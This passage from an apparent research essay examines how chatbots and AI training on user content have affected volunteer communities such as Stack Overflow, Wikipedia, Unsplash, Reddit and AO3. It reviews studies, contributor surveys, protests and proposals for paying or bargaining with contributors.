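The database leaves out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete the older ones, so the true fall is probably steeper. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives lower counts from the same database, with 3,314 questions in December 2025 and 1,076 in June 2026. Later deletions can't explain the gap, because PPC Land ran its query first. The two outlets probably counted slightly different sets of posts. On either count, Stack Overflow's monthly questions had fallen by more than 96% within about three years of ChatGPT's release.

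Chatbots are only one cause of Stack Overflow's decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, and nearly half of the fall since the peak came before ChatGPT. *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributes much of the early decline to strict moderation and reports that moderators and voters closed or downvoted nearly half of new users' questions.

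Still, the earlier decline was far too slow to explain the collapse. Stack Overflow received 969 questions in September 2026. If the earlier decline had continued at the same pace, the site would have received between 66,000 and 82,000, depending on whether one extends the decline by a fixed number or a fixed percentage each month. Strict moderation may have mattered in another way, by giving beginners whose questions moderators had closed a good reason to prefer a chatbot. In that case, moderation and chatbots both contributed to the same departures, and it makes little sense to assign each a separate share of the collapse.

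Nobody can repeat the 2023 comparison with recent data, because chatbots now affect the four comparison forums too. Russian and Chinese programmers have good chatbots of their own, and models have become very good at mathematics. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stopped their analysis in mid-2023 for this reason. The argument that chatbots caused the later losses therefore depends on the timing and size of those losses. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which summarises its annual surveys. Assistants built into code editors also now suggest fixes while programmers type, as Huxiu points out, so many problems never become questions.

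### Which questions disappeared

At least in the first six months, Stack Overflow lost much more to chatbots than easy questions it had already answered many times, whose loss would have mattered less. Duplicates made up only about 3% of posts, according to an estimate that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues cite, so removing all of them could not produce a 25% fall. They also found that the share of new posts with negative reader scores stayed flat. It should have dropped if ChatGPT had mostly displaced bad questions.

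Burtch and colleagues found some evidence that simpler questions were the first to disappear. After ChatGPT's release, the remaining questions contained more words of six letters or more, which they used as a sign of complexity. This is a crude measure, because a hard question such as "why does it leak" can contain only short words. The finding is still compatible with the result based on votes, because questions get more votes when many readers find them useful, and those questions are often easy.

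The studies disagree more seriously about who left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison forums, posts fell by about 8% among first-time posters, about 22% among people with between one and 100 earlier posts, and about 15% among those with more than 100. Burtch and colleagues found that users with newer accounts were the most likely to stop asking questions. However, they measured account age in days, and someone who joined last month may already have posted 20 times. The disagreement matters because a forum needs newcomers to replace the helpers who leave.

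By 2026, the number of questions had fallen by more than 99% from its November 2022 level. The missing questions could all have been easy ones only if more than 99% of the questions asked in November 2022 were easy.

Experienced users and experts cut back more on answering than on asking, perhaps because a good answer brings less recognition when fewer people visit. *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'* (Amir, 2026) reports on later research into experts leaving Stack Overflow. Huxiu adds that readers find it harder to recognise an expert's effort when AI-generated text is everywhere. Counts of answers can't distinguish experts who leave for lack of readers from those who leave in anger at AI training, so these studies can't rule out that resentment played some part.

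### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia had a version of this problem before chatbots. Google's search results have long displayed facts taken from Wikipedia, which spreads the encyclopedia's content but gives people less reason to visit. Researchers call this the "paradox of re-use".

Early studies of ChatGPT's effect on Wikipedia reached different conclusions. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) tracked page views, visitors, edits and editors in twelve language editions and found no fall in any of these measures. Page views and visitors rose after ChatGPT's release, but less in languages where ChatGPT was available. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compared articles with one another. Among new and popular articles, those that overlapped with what ChatGPT could write lost more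 readers and edits than those that didn't.

Both results could be right, because an edition can grow overall while readers abandon the articles that a chatbot replaces best. Comparing articles also can't measure the total loss, because it misses any decline that affected all of them equally.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported a clearer fall in October 2025. Marshall Miller, a product manager there, wrote that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. He blamed both AI answers in search engines and younger people turning to social video. The Foundation discovered the fall only after it improved its bot detection, because bots posing as people had inflated the figures for May and June. Similar bots may account for some of the growth that Reeves and colleagues found, which makes their reassuring result less certain.

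Miller warned that fewer visits could lead to fewer volunteers and donors, but did not report a measured fall in editing. Wikipedia's editors are better protected from a loss of visitors than Stack Overflow's helpers, who have less to do as soon as people stop asking questions. Editors can improve articles without waiting for a question, so losing a reader hurts Wikipedia years later, if that reader would have become an editor.

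### How photographers reacted to an AI dataset

The best evidence on resentment comes from Unsplash, a site where photographers post pictures that anyone may use for free. In the summer of 2020, Unsplash released a dataset of 25,000 of these pictures for AI research, including commercial research, and gave the photographers no way to opt out. Image generators didn't become widely available until two years later, so photographers who cut back on posting before then weren't doing so because they had lost their audience to these tools.

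In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) compared 8,298 photographers whose pictures were in an AI training dataset with 3,754 whose pictures were eligible but left out. Assuming both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, they estimate that inclusion reduced new uploads by about 37%.

Few photographers closed their accounts. The paper's results table implies that about 4.5% of those in the dataset did, compared with 3.8% of the others, although the text reverses these figures. The difference is fewer than 60 people. Pictures in the dataset were also more likely than others to stay on the site, which is surprising if their owners were angry enough to withdraw their work.

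Other findings do suggest a reaction to AI training. Professionals cut back more than amateurs, and they have more to lose when a company uses their pictures without paying. Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, where the researchers found no significant change. If the photographers had merely grown tired of photography, they should have posted less there too. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, a summary from one researcher's business school, also reports that these photographers were three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars AI training on its pictures. This last finding is harder to interpret, because ambitious photographers might have joined a paid service anyway.

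The study has two serious weaknesses. First, photographers in the dataset were already uploading more before the release, at an average of 3.44 pictures a month against 1.33 for those left out. People who upload a lot are more likely to have a picture chosen, and some are in an unusually busy period that would end anyway. Their uploads would fall further than the other group's even if nobody had heard of the dataset. Second, the result depends on the statistical method. The researchers found no effect when they analysed the full sample with a Poisson model, a standard tool for counts such as monthly uploads.

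The gap between the groups widened after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion and similar image generators became widely available. Esade links this to growing public awareness of generative AI. But the generators could also replace stock photographs, so from then on the gap may reflect substitution as well as resentment. The comparison would remove the effect of this competition only if it hurt both groups equally, and the more active photographers may have been hurt more.

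Nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. A professional may hold back pictures hoping to sell them later, a business decision that fits the title's word "strategic" but not "resentment". The study makes it likely that some people contribute less when they learn that a company will train on their work, but the 37% figure is too fragile to apply to other sites. It is a particularly poor guide to volunteers like Ana, who don't sell what they post.

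Even if the estimate is right, the damage to Unsplash's whole collection was modest. The researchers estimate that over three years the release reduced the variety of new images by about 4% and increased repetition by 2.5%.

### Websites that shut out crawlers

Website owners can also withhold their content, usually through a file called robots.txt that lists the automated programs they want to keep out. The file is only a request, and crawlers often ignore it.

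In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) examined about 14,000 web domains whose pages appear in widely used training datasets. In the year from 2023 to 2024, owners used robots.txt, a file that crawlers read, to close off at least 5% of the text in C4, a large public collection of web pages, and at least 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service forbade crawling for 45% of C4, so many owners had prohibited crawling in their legal terms but not in robots.txt.

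Restrictions have since become easier to impose. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. It reported that more than a million existing customers had already chosen to block them. Unlike robots.txt, this stops the crawlers that Cloudflare can identify. However, some AI companies disguise their crawlers, and newer ways for website owners to state their wishes have had little uptake, according to Macpherson and Tumadóttir. They also say news publishers are leading the move to block crawlers.

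These numbers are weak evidence of what unpaid contributors want, because a site's owner decides whether to block crawlers and contributors usually have no vote. Some owners, such as Reddit, block crawlers to sell access, and others block them because they can't afford the traffic. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots accounted for about 35% of its page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, because they request many obscure pages that aren't cached. A volunteer-run site with the same problem might block crawlers even if every member were happy to have their work used for training.

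The percentages also describe text that developers had already collected, so blocking crawlers now mostly protects future posts.

### Whether readers are worse off

A decline in posting doesn't necessarily harm readers. Suppose 500 programmers run into the same fault. On a forum, one of them asks about it, Ana spends half an hour writing an answer, and the other 499 find it with a search engine. With a good chatbot, all 500 get a fix in a minute and Ana saves half an hour. But if the fault is new and the chatbot gets it wrong, 500 people may struggle separately, and whoever solves it may never post the solution.

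In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) uses an economic model to give an optimistic answer. In the model, people contribute because they want a shared resource to exist, but each would prefer someone else to do the work. When an AI system trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, people have more incentive to make contributions that take more effort, so the combined quality of human and AI contributions rises.

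The increase in complex questions in early 2023 fits this prediction fairly well, but the years since do not, because people have almost stopped asking questions on Stack Overflow, whether easy or difficult. In the model, the AI adds to the same public resource as the volunteers, but a chatbot's answer normally goes to one customer, and the company keeps the log. Later programmers can't find that answer, correct it or warn others that it no longer works. Rival AI companies can't train on it either, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard as a threat to competition.

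*Coding Alone?*, a May 2026 study of developers on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, suggests that public discussion from other sites has not simply moved there. For individual developers, the link between producing more code and taking part in public reviews and comments weakened. Exchanges between projects and with new people also declined, but by less. The study measures public participation, so it can't show whether developers are learning less or have found private ways to help one another.

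Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community argued in October 2026 that those predicting the site's death mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge, as Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reported. This is true of the archive, which anyone can still read, but it doesn't explain where public answers about future software will come from.

Programmers have switched to chatbots in large numbers, so most who have a good one are probably better off when they need to fix a bug. Those likely to be worse off are people who can't use a chatbot, people with bugs that chatbots get wrong, and members who valued the forum for its own sake. No study has added up these gains and losses.

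### Whether the forum's own answers caused its decline

The displacement claim also depends on the company having built its chatbot from forum members' work. There is strong evidence that chatbots drew people away from Stack Overflow, but the evidence that the site's own answers made this possible is mostly indirect.

Both early studies found larger falls in subjects with more public material for models to learn from. But they measured that material partly by counting projects on GitHub, and a model might have learned Python from those projects and from manuals without reading any forum. A direct test would be to train two identical models, except that one is trained without Stack Overflow's archive, and compare how many programmers prefer each model to the forum. Del Rio-Chanona, Burtch and their colleagues could not do this because they were observing a commercial product from outside.

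Forum answers were probably important to the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which had few ways to learn how to diagnose a fault except from people's explanations. Reinforcement learning has since reduced that dependence, so a company today might still build an agent good enough to keep programmers away from Stack Overflow without training on any forum answers. The displacement claim is therefore more convincing for the 25% fall in the first six months than for the near-total collapse that followed, even though the collapse did far more harm to the community.

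AI developers have openly trained on Wikipedia's articles for years, so the link between the community's work and the product is clear, but the measured loss of readers is small and nobody has established a general fall in editing. Reddit's programming boards had no detectable losses by March 2023, although their members' posts were also training material. Training AI on a community's work doesn't by itself drive people away. The damage also depends on whether members came mainly for answers and whether the community needs a steady supply of questions.

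## What contributors say and how they have protested

Counts of posts and uploads can't show why people contribute less, so researchers also have to ask them. They have asked professional writers and artists far more often than they have asked forum members or Wikipedia editors. The best evidence about people like Ana comes from programmers who publish their code for free.

### Programmers whose code trained a model

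In 2022 BigCode, a research project led by the AI company Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack, a large collection of code from GitHub for training models. BigCode chose code under permissive licences, which allow nearly any reuse. It also published a tool that let programmers check whether The Stack contained their work and ask to have it removed.

*The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed code. They liked the tool, but no one interviewed wanted to opt out. This probably has a lot to do with who took part. BigCode's own members ran the research and found participants through a research institute and through events such as Open Data Day, which attract people who believe in sharing. BigCode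 also meant to release its models for others to use, so these answers are little evidence of how contributors would feel about a company that sells access to a closed model.

By the time BigCode trained its StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out of its dataset, The Stack. Some said BigCode should have asked first, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying. Others worried about legal liability or personal information, or thought their code was too bad to learn from. They were a tiny share of the programmers in The Stack, but the rest didn't necessarily agree to be included, since many may never have heard of it. Opting out also didn't always remove someone's code, because other people had often copied it into their own projects.

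*What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (2025) reports on a later survey that included six of the people who had opted out. The survey team recruited the other 26 respondents through social media, mailing lists and emails to academics. About two thirds of all respondents were researchers. Before showing them any options, the survey team asked what "ethically sourced" code generation should mean and what might go wrong without it. The table lists the answers related to unpaid work and the version of the labour-based objection each fits best. The last three rows include answers to both questions.

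| Point raised | Respondents out of 32 | Closest version of the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing or copyright | 15 | Consent, where a licence sets conditions |
| Credit for sources | 7 | Consent or fair share |
| Asking for consent | 6 | Consent |
| Exploitation of open-source developers | 5 | Exploitation |
| Pay for the authors of training data | 3 | Ownership, exploitation or fair share |
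| Harm to open-source communities | 3 | Displacement |

Only three of the 32 people mentioned pay when they defined ethical sourcing. One of the five who mentioned exploitation complained that developers lacked "the recognition or compensation they deserve", so some of that group probably wanted money too. Even if all five did, and the two groups didn't overlap, the total would be eight. Licensing was a much more common concern, though the phrase "ethically sourced" may have led people to think about rules for suppliers.

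Three of the six people who had opted out said developers should ask first. One wanted them to ask even about code under the permissive MIT licence, if its author had released it before language models became common. Two respondents, however, didn't care where the training code came from as long as the model's code worked.

*Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026), a study of online discussions about GitHub's Copilot, also quotes a programmer's complaint about credit: "Even licenses like MIT require to give attribution, which Copilot isn't doing." This programmer had already agreed to let anyone use the code for free and wanted only the attribution that the licence required in return.

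### Wikipedia editors and social media users

For the article *An Endangered Species*, Matt Vetter, Jialei Jiang and Zachary McDowell interviewed six experienced Wikipedia contributors. According to IUP's *Vetter Publishes Article on Wikipedia's Role in Training Large Languages Models* (2025), the interviews raised concerns about what contributors had expected, whether anyone can trace where a model's data came from, and how unclear Wikipedia's role in training is. Six interviews can't show how common these concerns are among tens of thousands of editors.

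Some volunteers are angrier with the Wikimedia Foundation than with AI companies. The Foundation's Wikimedia Enterprise service charges large companies for faster and more convenient access to Wikipedia's text. An undated forum post, *Wikipedia turned on its volunteers now its coming for its workers*, calls this a betrayal, arguing that the Foundation is selling privileged access to free labour while AI companies ignore the share-alike terms under which volunteers wrote. Reddit's users could make much the same complaint about Reddit, although the Foundation is a charity and anyone can still copy Wikipedia for free.

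White, who has defended free reuse of Wikipedia, suggests that contributors replace the complaint "wait, not like that" with "wait, not *only* like that". Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* reports that the Foundation wants AI companies to give credit and financial support. Both demands fit the fair-share claim, but neither would bring individual editors any money.

Ordinary social media users seem to object mainly to companies using their posts without their knowledge or consent. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects complaints about AI from social media, quotes someone who had only just learned that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. Another person found that opting out required screenshots proving that the company's models had their personal information. These complaints are about consent and would apply equally to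 a holiday photo that took no work. Since the study looked for complaints, it can't show what share of users object.

### The public and people who build AI

In 2025, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or develop AI whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". The industry normally gets its data this way. Among the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes, compared with 64% and 31% of practitioners.

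The paper presents this as a result about copyrighted material, but the question didn't mention copyright, so the answers are more relevant to forum posts. The wording may have encouraged people to say no, because "explicit informed consent" is a phrase from medical ethics and few people like the idea of doing without it. Asking whether a free chatbot may learn from public web pages might have produced a different result.

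The researchers also used a convenience sample, recruiting whoever they could reach through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in one another's surveys. Most respondents were European. The gap between the two groups is probably real because it is so large, but the exact percentages don't describe any country's population. The researchers did not ask whether respondents would accept payment or credit instead of consent.

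### Writers and artists

Professionals object more strongly than BigCode's participants did, and they have more to lose because, unlike Ana, who earns nothing from her answers, they depend on their work for income. *FicSim* cites a 2023 survey of about 2,400 members of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which 96% opposed training on their work without consent. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports that 59% of the novelists surveyed said they knew AI companies had trained on their work without permission or payment, and 39% said AI had already reduced their income.

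Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, held interviews of about an hour each with 33 North American writers, including people who write fan fiction or publish for free. They recruited the writers through personal contacts, cold emails and writers' forums, including forums for people who use AI. The writers wanted their work respected as skilled and time-consuming labour, but found it hard to say what they had contributed to a model when each person's share was so small. Some cared a great deal about whether a company, a charity or a university would do the training. Overall, the imbalance of power worried them more than the technology did, which fits the claim that training on their work is exploitative.

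In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all the creative workers interviewed wanted companies to ask before training on their work. They also wanted to know how long a company would keep their work, and the study found that people's decisions change as the technology advances. Consent given once, with a click when someone joins a site, can't account for those changes.

For some writers, permission and payment would not be enough. *Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) surveyed 137 people who had earned any money from fiction. Their median writing income was $1,500, which makes them closer to volunteers than the word "professional" suggests. The paper first analysed the written answers of queer and disabled writers, who were greatly over-represented because of how participants were recruited. These writers thought it unethical to train on copyrighted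 work without permission, but they also thought AI didn't help with what they wanted from writing. The second belief is a dislike of AI and not a form of the labour-based objection, so someone who holds it could still object to a model trained entirely on the work of willing, well-paid contributors.

Large majorities support licensing, but this doesn't show how many people mainly want money. When the British government consulted on AI and copyright, 88% of the 10,112 responses submitted through its website favoured requiring licences, and 3% supported the government's preferred system, in which creators would have to opt out. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) describes these respondents as creators, and people who answer consultations usually feel strongly. A licence also combines permission with payment, so people who would refuse every offer could choose the same option as people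 who would accept the first one.

No large survey seems to have asked forum members or Wikipedia editors to choose between money, credit, a right to refuse and support for their community. The small studies of programmers suggest that most would not put money first. Money and permission are harder to separate for novelists, because they earn a living by selling permission to use their work.

### Reddit's shutdown in 2023

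The largest protest by unpaid contributors in this period was only indirectly about AI. In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, the interface that outside software uses to read the site. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told *The New York Times* that the company didn't need to give its valuable data to some of the world's largest companies for free. But the charges also applied to small developers whose apps people used to read and moderate Reddit. Christian Selig, who made the popular app Apollo, calculated that he would owe about $20 million a year.

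On 12 June moderators made more than 8,000 Reddit communities private, most for a planned two days. They wanted affordable prices for apps, protection for their moderation tools, and continued access for blind users who relied on other companies' software. Their main demands did not include wages or an end to AI training.

Reddit exempted some non-commercial accessibility apps and said most moderation tools would stay free, but it kept its prices, and Apollo closed at the end of the month. Because Reddit owned the site, it could reopen communities that moderators had closed. When some stayed private, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them, and most reopened.

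The number of communities that closed is a poor measure of how many users objected, because moderators often made the decision. Some held votes first, while others closed communities whose members wanted to keep talking. The protest is better evidence of the moderators' position. They lost tools partly because Reddit wanted AI companies to pay for posts, and they received no share of the licence fees that followed.

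*PETLP* (2025), a paper on using social media data in research, quotes Reddit terms that bar developers who use the API from training a model on posts without the rights holder's permission. The rights holder is usually the user who wrote the post. Yet Reddit sells AI companies access under separate contracts without asking each user.

### Stack Overflow and OpenAI

Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in June 2023 after the company restricted their power to remove answers they suspected a chatbot had written. They also wanted the company to resume releasing its public archive, which it had stopped doing out of concern about AI developers using it. They were willing to let AI companies have the archive if that was necessary to keep it open to everyone. After about two months of negotiation, the strikers won clearer rules for removing AI-generated answers and a commitment to keep the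 archive available.

In May 2024 Stack Overflow announced that it would give OpenAI access to its questions and answers, and that OpenAI would credit the site in ChatGPT. Some users responded by trying to delete their best answers. The site doesn't let users delete an answer that the asker has accepted, so some replaced the text with a protest message. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts for a week. The company held that an answer becomes part of a shared resource, and that authors can't remove it if other people may find it useful.

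The users had accepted the site's terms and its share-alike licence, both of which say that permission to use a post can't be withdrawn. There is a good reason for this rule, since it keeps answers available to people who need them later. Still, it left contributors with little to bargain with. They could stop writing new answers, but they had no vote on the agreement and couldn't take back their old ones.

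The deletions had no practical effect, since OpenAI could already have downloaded the archive and the agreement went ahead. The protesters had no common demands. Some objected that nobody had asked them, some that the company would profit, and some that a chatbot could repeat their answers without naming them. The promised credit to Stack Overflow partly addressed the last complaint, though a link to the site may do little for the person who wrote the answer.

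### Fan writers and the 2025 dataset

Fan writers had more success in 2025, when they demanded the removal of the Hugging Face dataset of Archive of Our Own (AO3) stories. The organisation behind AO3 sent a copyright notice, many writers sent their own, and Hugging Face disabled access. This happened quickly because the dataset contained whole stories under their authors' names, so the writers didn't need a new theory about labour. A model trained on the stories would have been much harder to challenge.

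The takedown had limited success because the uploader disputed it and copies appeared on other sites. Many writers then restricted their stories to people with an AO3 account. This makes scraping harder, but it also stops readers without an account from reading the stories or commenting on them.

AO3's lawyers argued to the US Copyright Office in 2023 that fan writers should be able to opt out of training. Some writers will still let researchers use their stories if asked properly. *FicSim* asked each author for permission, consulted members of fan communities, and promised not to use the stories to train models. For these writers, at least, it mattered who wanted the stories, what for, and whether they could refuse.

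### Protests in 2026

On 29 September 2026, the Dutch journalists' association, the authors' association and Lira, which collects royalties for writers, demonstrated outside Meta's office in Amsterdam. Van der Ceelen (2026) reports in *Opstand.ai* that they wanted control over the use of their texts and fair compensation. A spokesperson for the authors' association said that writers, translators and journalists "make a living from their work". Most Wikipedia editors could not make the same complaint, because they do not earn a living from editing.

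Some novelists have protested on the copyright pages of their books. *Don’t train your model on my novel* finds that a sizeable minority of recent novels carry a statement there forbidding AI training. The statements probably have no legal force, but they let authors refuse publicly and see that others are doing the same.

Wikipedia's volunteers have concentrated on keeping AI-generated text out. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a clear majority on the German Wikipedia voted for strict limits on it in February 2026. The English edition now bans AI-generated articles, and IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) describes the aim as a "purely human-written corpus". Editors can enforce these rules themselves, but they can't stop a company from training on articles that anyone may copy.

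An editor might dislike articles full of invented references and still welcome models that learn from Wikipedia. The bans therefore aren't evidence of what editors think about training. Editors also make Wikipedia more valuable to AI companies when they keep AI-generated text out, because human-written text that volunteers have checked is particularly useful for training.

### The extra work for moderators

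Sarah Gilbert is a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026), she explains that Reddit's voting system rewards speed. A historian may need hours to write a careful answer, while a chatbot's answer appears in seconds and collects votes in the meantime. Moderators therefore have to remove the chatbot's answer quickly, or the better answer may never get an audience. Besides judging whether a writer has expertise, they now have to judge whether the writer is a person.

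The AskHistorians moderators have sometimes banned real people after mistaking them for bots, and Gilbert has seen people withdraw from the community after a false accusation. Members also accuse one another. They have accused a famous historian who had contributed for years, and they often accuse people who have disabilities or are still learning English. The moderators delete public accusations and hear appeals, which adds to their work.

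AskHistorians is unusually strict, so its moderators probably have more of this work than most. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) examined the rules of more than 300,000 Reddit communities and found that few had any about AI, although the number had more than doubled in a year. These rules were more common in large communities and in those about art or celebrities, and less common in support groups. The reasons given for them were mostly quality and authenticity. Nobody has measured how many hours this work adds across Reddit, and the estimate of 466 hours of moderation a day dates from before ChatGPT.

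This burden comes from what AI models produce, so a model trained only on licensed text would also cause it. It still strengthens the claim that moderators are exploited. They spend their evenings removing machine-made text, work that Gilbert calls "profoundly un-fun". Reddit then sells the cleaner archive to companies such as OpenAI, whose products generated some of the text the moderators removed.

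### People who object and stay

People often keep using services they object to. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 90% of the public respondents opposed training without consent, yet more than half used chatbots in their free time, so at least 40% must have done both. Reddit has more than doubled its daily users since the shutdown, and few of the photographers in the Unsplash dataset closed their accounts.

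Contributors who protested but stayed may still have been serious, since leaving a community also means losing friends there. Someone can also stay and do less, by posting shorter answers or no longer helping with moderation, which would not show up in a count of open accounts.

The contributors who protest and those who quietly leave may be different people. A user who replaces an answer with an angry message still cares about the site, while someone who has lost interest stops logging in. To find out how often objections lead people to leave, researchers would have to ask a random sample of contributors for their views and then follow their accounts for a year or two. The existing surveys record opinions but not what people did next, and the existing studies of posting and uploads track behaviour but not the reasons for it.

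## Proposals for payment, bargaining and giving back

The few programmers that researchers have asked mostly put permission and credit ahead of money, yet the most detailed proposals are about payment. Under some, the money would go directly to Ana, under others only to the company that runs her forum, and under a few to everyone in the country, whether or not they had ever written an answer.

### Paying each contributor

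*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* (Pasquale, Malone and Ting, 2025) proposes a new exclusive right to license AI training, called a "learnright". A copyright holder could charge a company for training on a work, or refuse. Pasquale and colleagues argue for a right against machines in particular because AI systems process text far faster and more cheaply than people do. Other scholars have suggested levies or compulsory licences, but Pasquale and colleagues would leave the price to the market. They expect reasonable terms because a model can learn from so many sources.

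A learnright would turn the ownership claim into law and also answer the consent claim, since Ana could say no. But the abundance of sources that keeps prices reasonable would also push the price of her answers towards zero. She might gain more from her share-alike licence, which the company can ignore only if training is fair use. If training needed a licence, the company would probably have to rely on Ana's and so have to credit her. The forum's owner could get round this by adding learnrights to the terms that members click to accept. Moderators would get nothing, because they have no works to license.

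A statutory licence lets anyone use a work for a fee set by law, and the author can't refuse. The United States has had one for songs since 1909, so once a song is released, any band can record it by paying the official rate. Applied to AI, this would resemble the unjust-enrichment remedy, with a regulator setting the price instead of a court. It would give up the consent claim entirely. It would also be harder to run than the song licence, because a recording uses one song and the label counts the copies, while a model uses billions of items. The fees would have to be pooled, and somebody would have to decide how to divide them.

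The stock photo company Shutterstock has run such a pool since 2022. Its Contributor Fund pays photographers a share of what the company earns by licensing datasets, based on how much of each dataset is theirs. This avoids having to measure what each picture adds to a model. Reddit could easily copy the scheme, since it has a record of who wrote every post. But Ana would earn less than $5 for her 400 answers at the price of Reddit's first contracts.

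### How payment can cost creators their sales

Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, use an economic model to show that payment can change how a platform treats the people it pays. The platform in the model resembles Shutterstock, which sells photographers' pictures alongside images from its own generator. The model has two creators, one better than the other, and customers with different tastes. A generator trained on both creators' work can match any customer's taste exactly. The platform sets one price for the creators' work and another for generated work.

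If the platform doesn't pay for training, creators must let it train on their work in order to join, and they earn only from their own sales. A creator whose sales don't cover her costs leaves and takes her training data with her. To avoid losing that data, the platform keeps human-made work cheap enough for the weaker creator to stay.

With payment, the creators also split part of the generator's revenue equally, so the weaker creator can cover her costs without selling anything. The platform no longer has to protect her sales, so it raises the price of human-made work, and most customers switch to the generator.

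The table applies the paper's formulas to its example values, in which creators receive 30% of the relevant revenue. Prices are in the model's own units.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 12.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 42.5% | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy generated work | None | 60% | 92.5% |
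| Customers who buy nothing here | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Price of human-made work | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of generated work | None | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The generator is equally good and equally expensive with and without payment, so the extra displacement comes entirely from the higher price of human-made work. Both creators still earn more with payment, in this example about 15 times as much for the weaker one and about two and a half times as much for the stronger one. The platform's profit falls by about 9%, so it would pay only if the law required it to. Customers also lose, because those who preferred human-made work either pay more for it or switch to a generator priced at the most they are willing to pay.

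Whether this result is good depends on what the creators want. A photographer who needs the income should welcome it, but one who wants people to choose her pictures would be worse off despite being paid more.

The result depends on the assumptions that the platform sells the creators' work itself, that its generator earns nothing without their data, and that a creator who leaves can take her data away. The effect weakens if the generator is hard to use, because customers then go back to the creators. If the platform pays creators according to how much their data improves the generator, a displaced creator whose data adds little may earn too little to stay.

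Ana's forum meets almost none of these conditions. It sells nothing, so it can't use prices to steer readers away from her. She can't take her answers with her if she leaves, because old copies of the archive exist, and the company that trains on them usually doesn't own the forum. The model therefore gives no reason to think that Ana would lose readers if she were paid. A looser version of the model might apply to Reddit, which needs a steady supply of new posts and attracts them partly by giving contributors an audience. If Reddit could buy posts, it would have less reason to care whether anyone read them. But at about a cent a post, few people would keep writing for the money.

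### Levies and dividends

A levy would charge AI companies a percentage of their revenue, regardless of whose work they used. Many European countries already have a similar levy for private copying. Buyers of blank discs, phones or printers pay a small charge, which collecting societies divide among artists and authors.

A levy on AI revenue could raise a large sum in total but would pay each person little. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year. A 5% levy on this would raise $5 billion a year. If AI companies have trained on the writing of a billion people, each person would get $5 a year. If the money went to 1,000 online communities instead, each would get $5 million a year.

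Five dollars a year would hardly satisfy anyone who thinks the company stole from them, and identifying and paying a billion people could use up much of the money. Dividing the money by how much each person wrote would help the most active contributors. If 1% of contributors had written half the material, they would average $250 a year. But paying for new posts this way would encourage people to flood forums with machine-made text, which moderators would have to remove. A levy could avoid this by paying only for posts written before a fixed date.

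A data dividend can also go to the whole public. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested a data dividend in 2019 without saying how it would work. Split among about 340 million Americans, the $5 billion would come to roughly $15 each. This would suit someone who thinks the whole public has a claim on the companies, but it does little to satisfy the fair-share claim.

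Grants to communities fit the fair-share claim best, and they are the only kind of levy payment likely to help moderators. Five million dollars is more than the estimated $3.4 million a year that all of Reddit's moderation would have cost at American pay rates in 2020. Deciding who receives the money would be difficult. Most Reddit communities have no bank account or legal existence apart from Reddit, so the company could end up with it. Whoever chose the thousand communities would also have power over them, because a forum that depended on a yearly grant might hesitate to criticise the people who awarded it.

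### Data strikes and data unions

In a data strike, contributors withhold or delete their work together to gain bargaining power. The computer scientists Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated such strikes in a 2019 paper, using a public collection of film ratings. They removed the ratings of different shares of users, retrained a program that recommends films, and measured how much worse its recommendations became. Large strikes made the recommendations substantially worse, but small ones made little difference to everyone else because the remaining users had rated the same films in similar ways.

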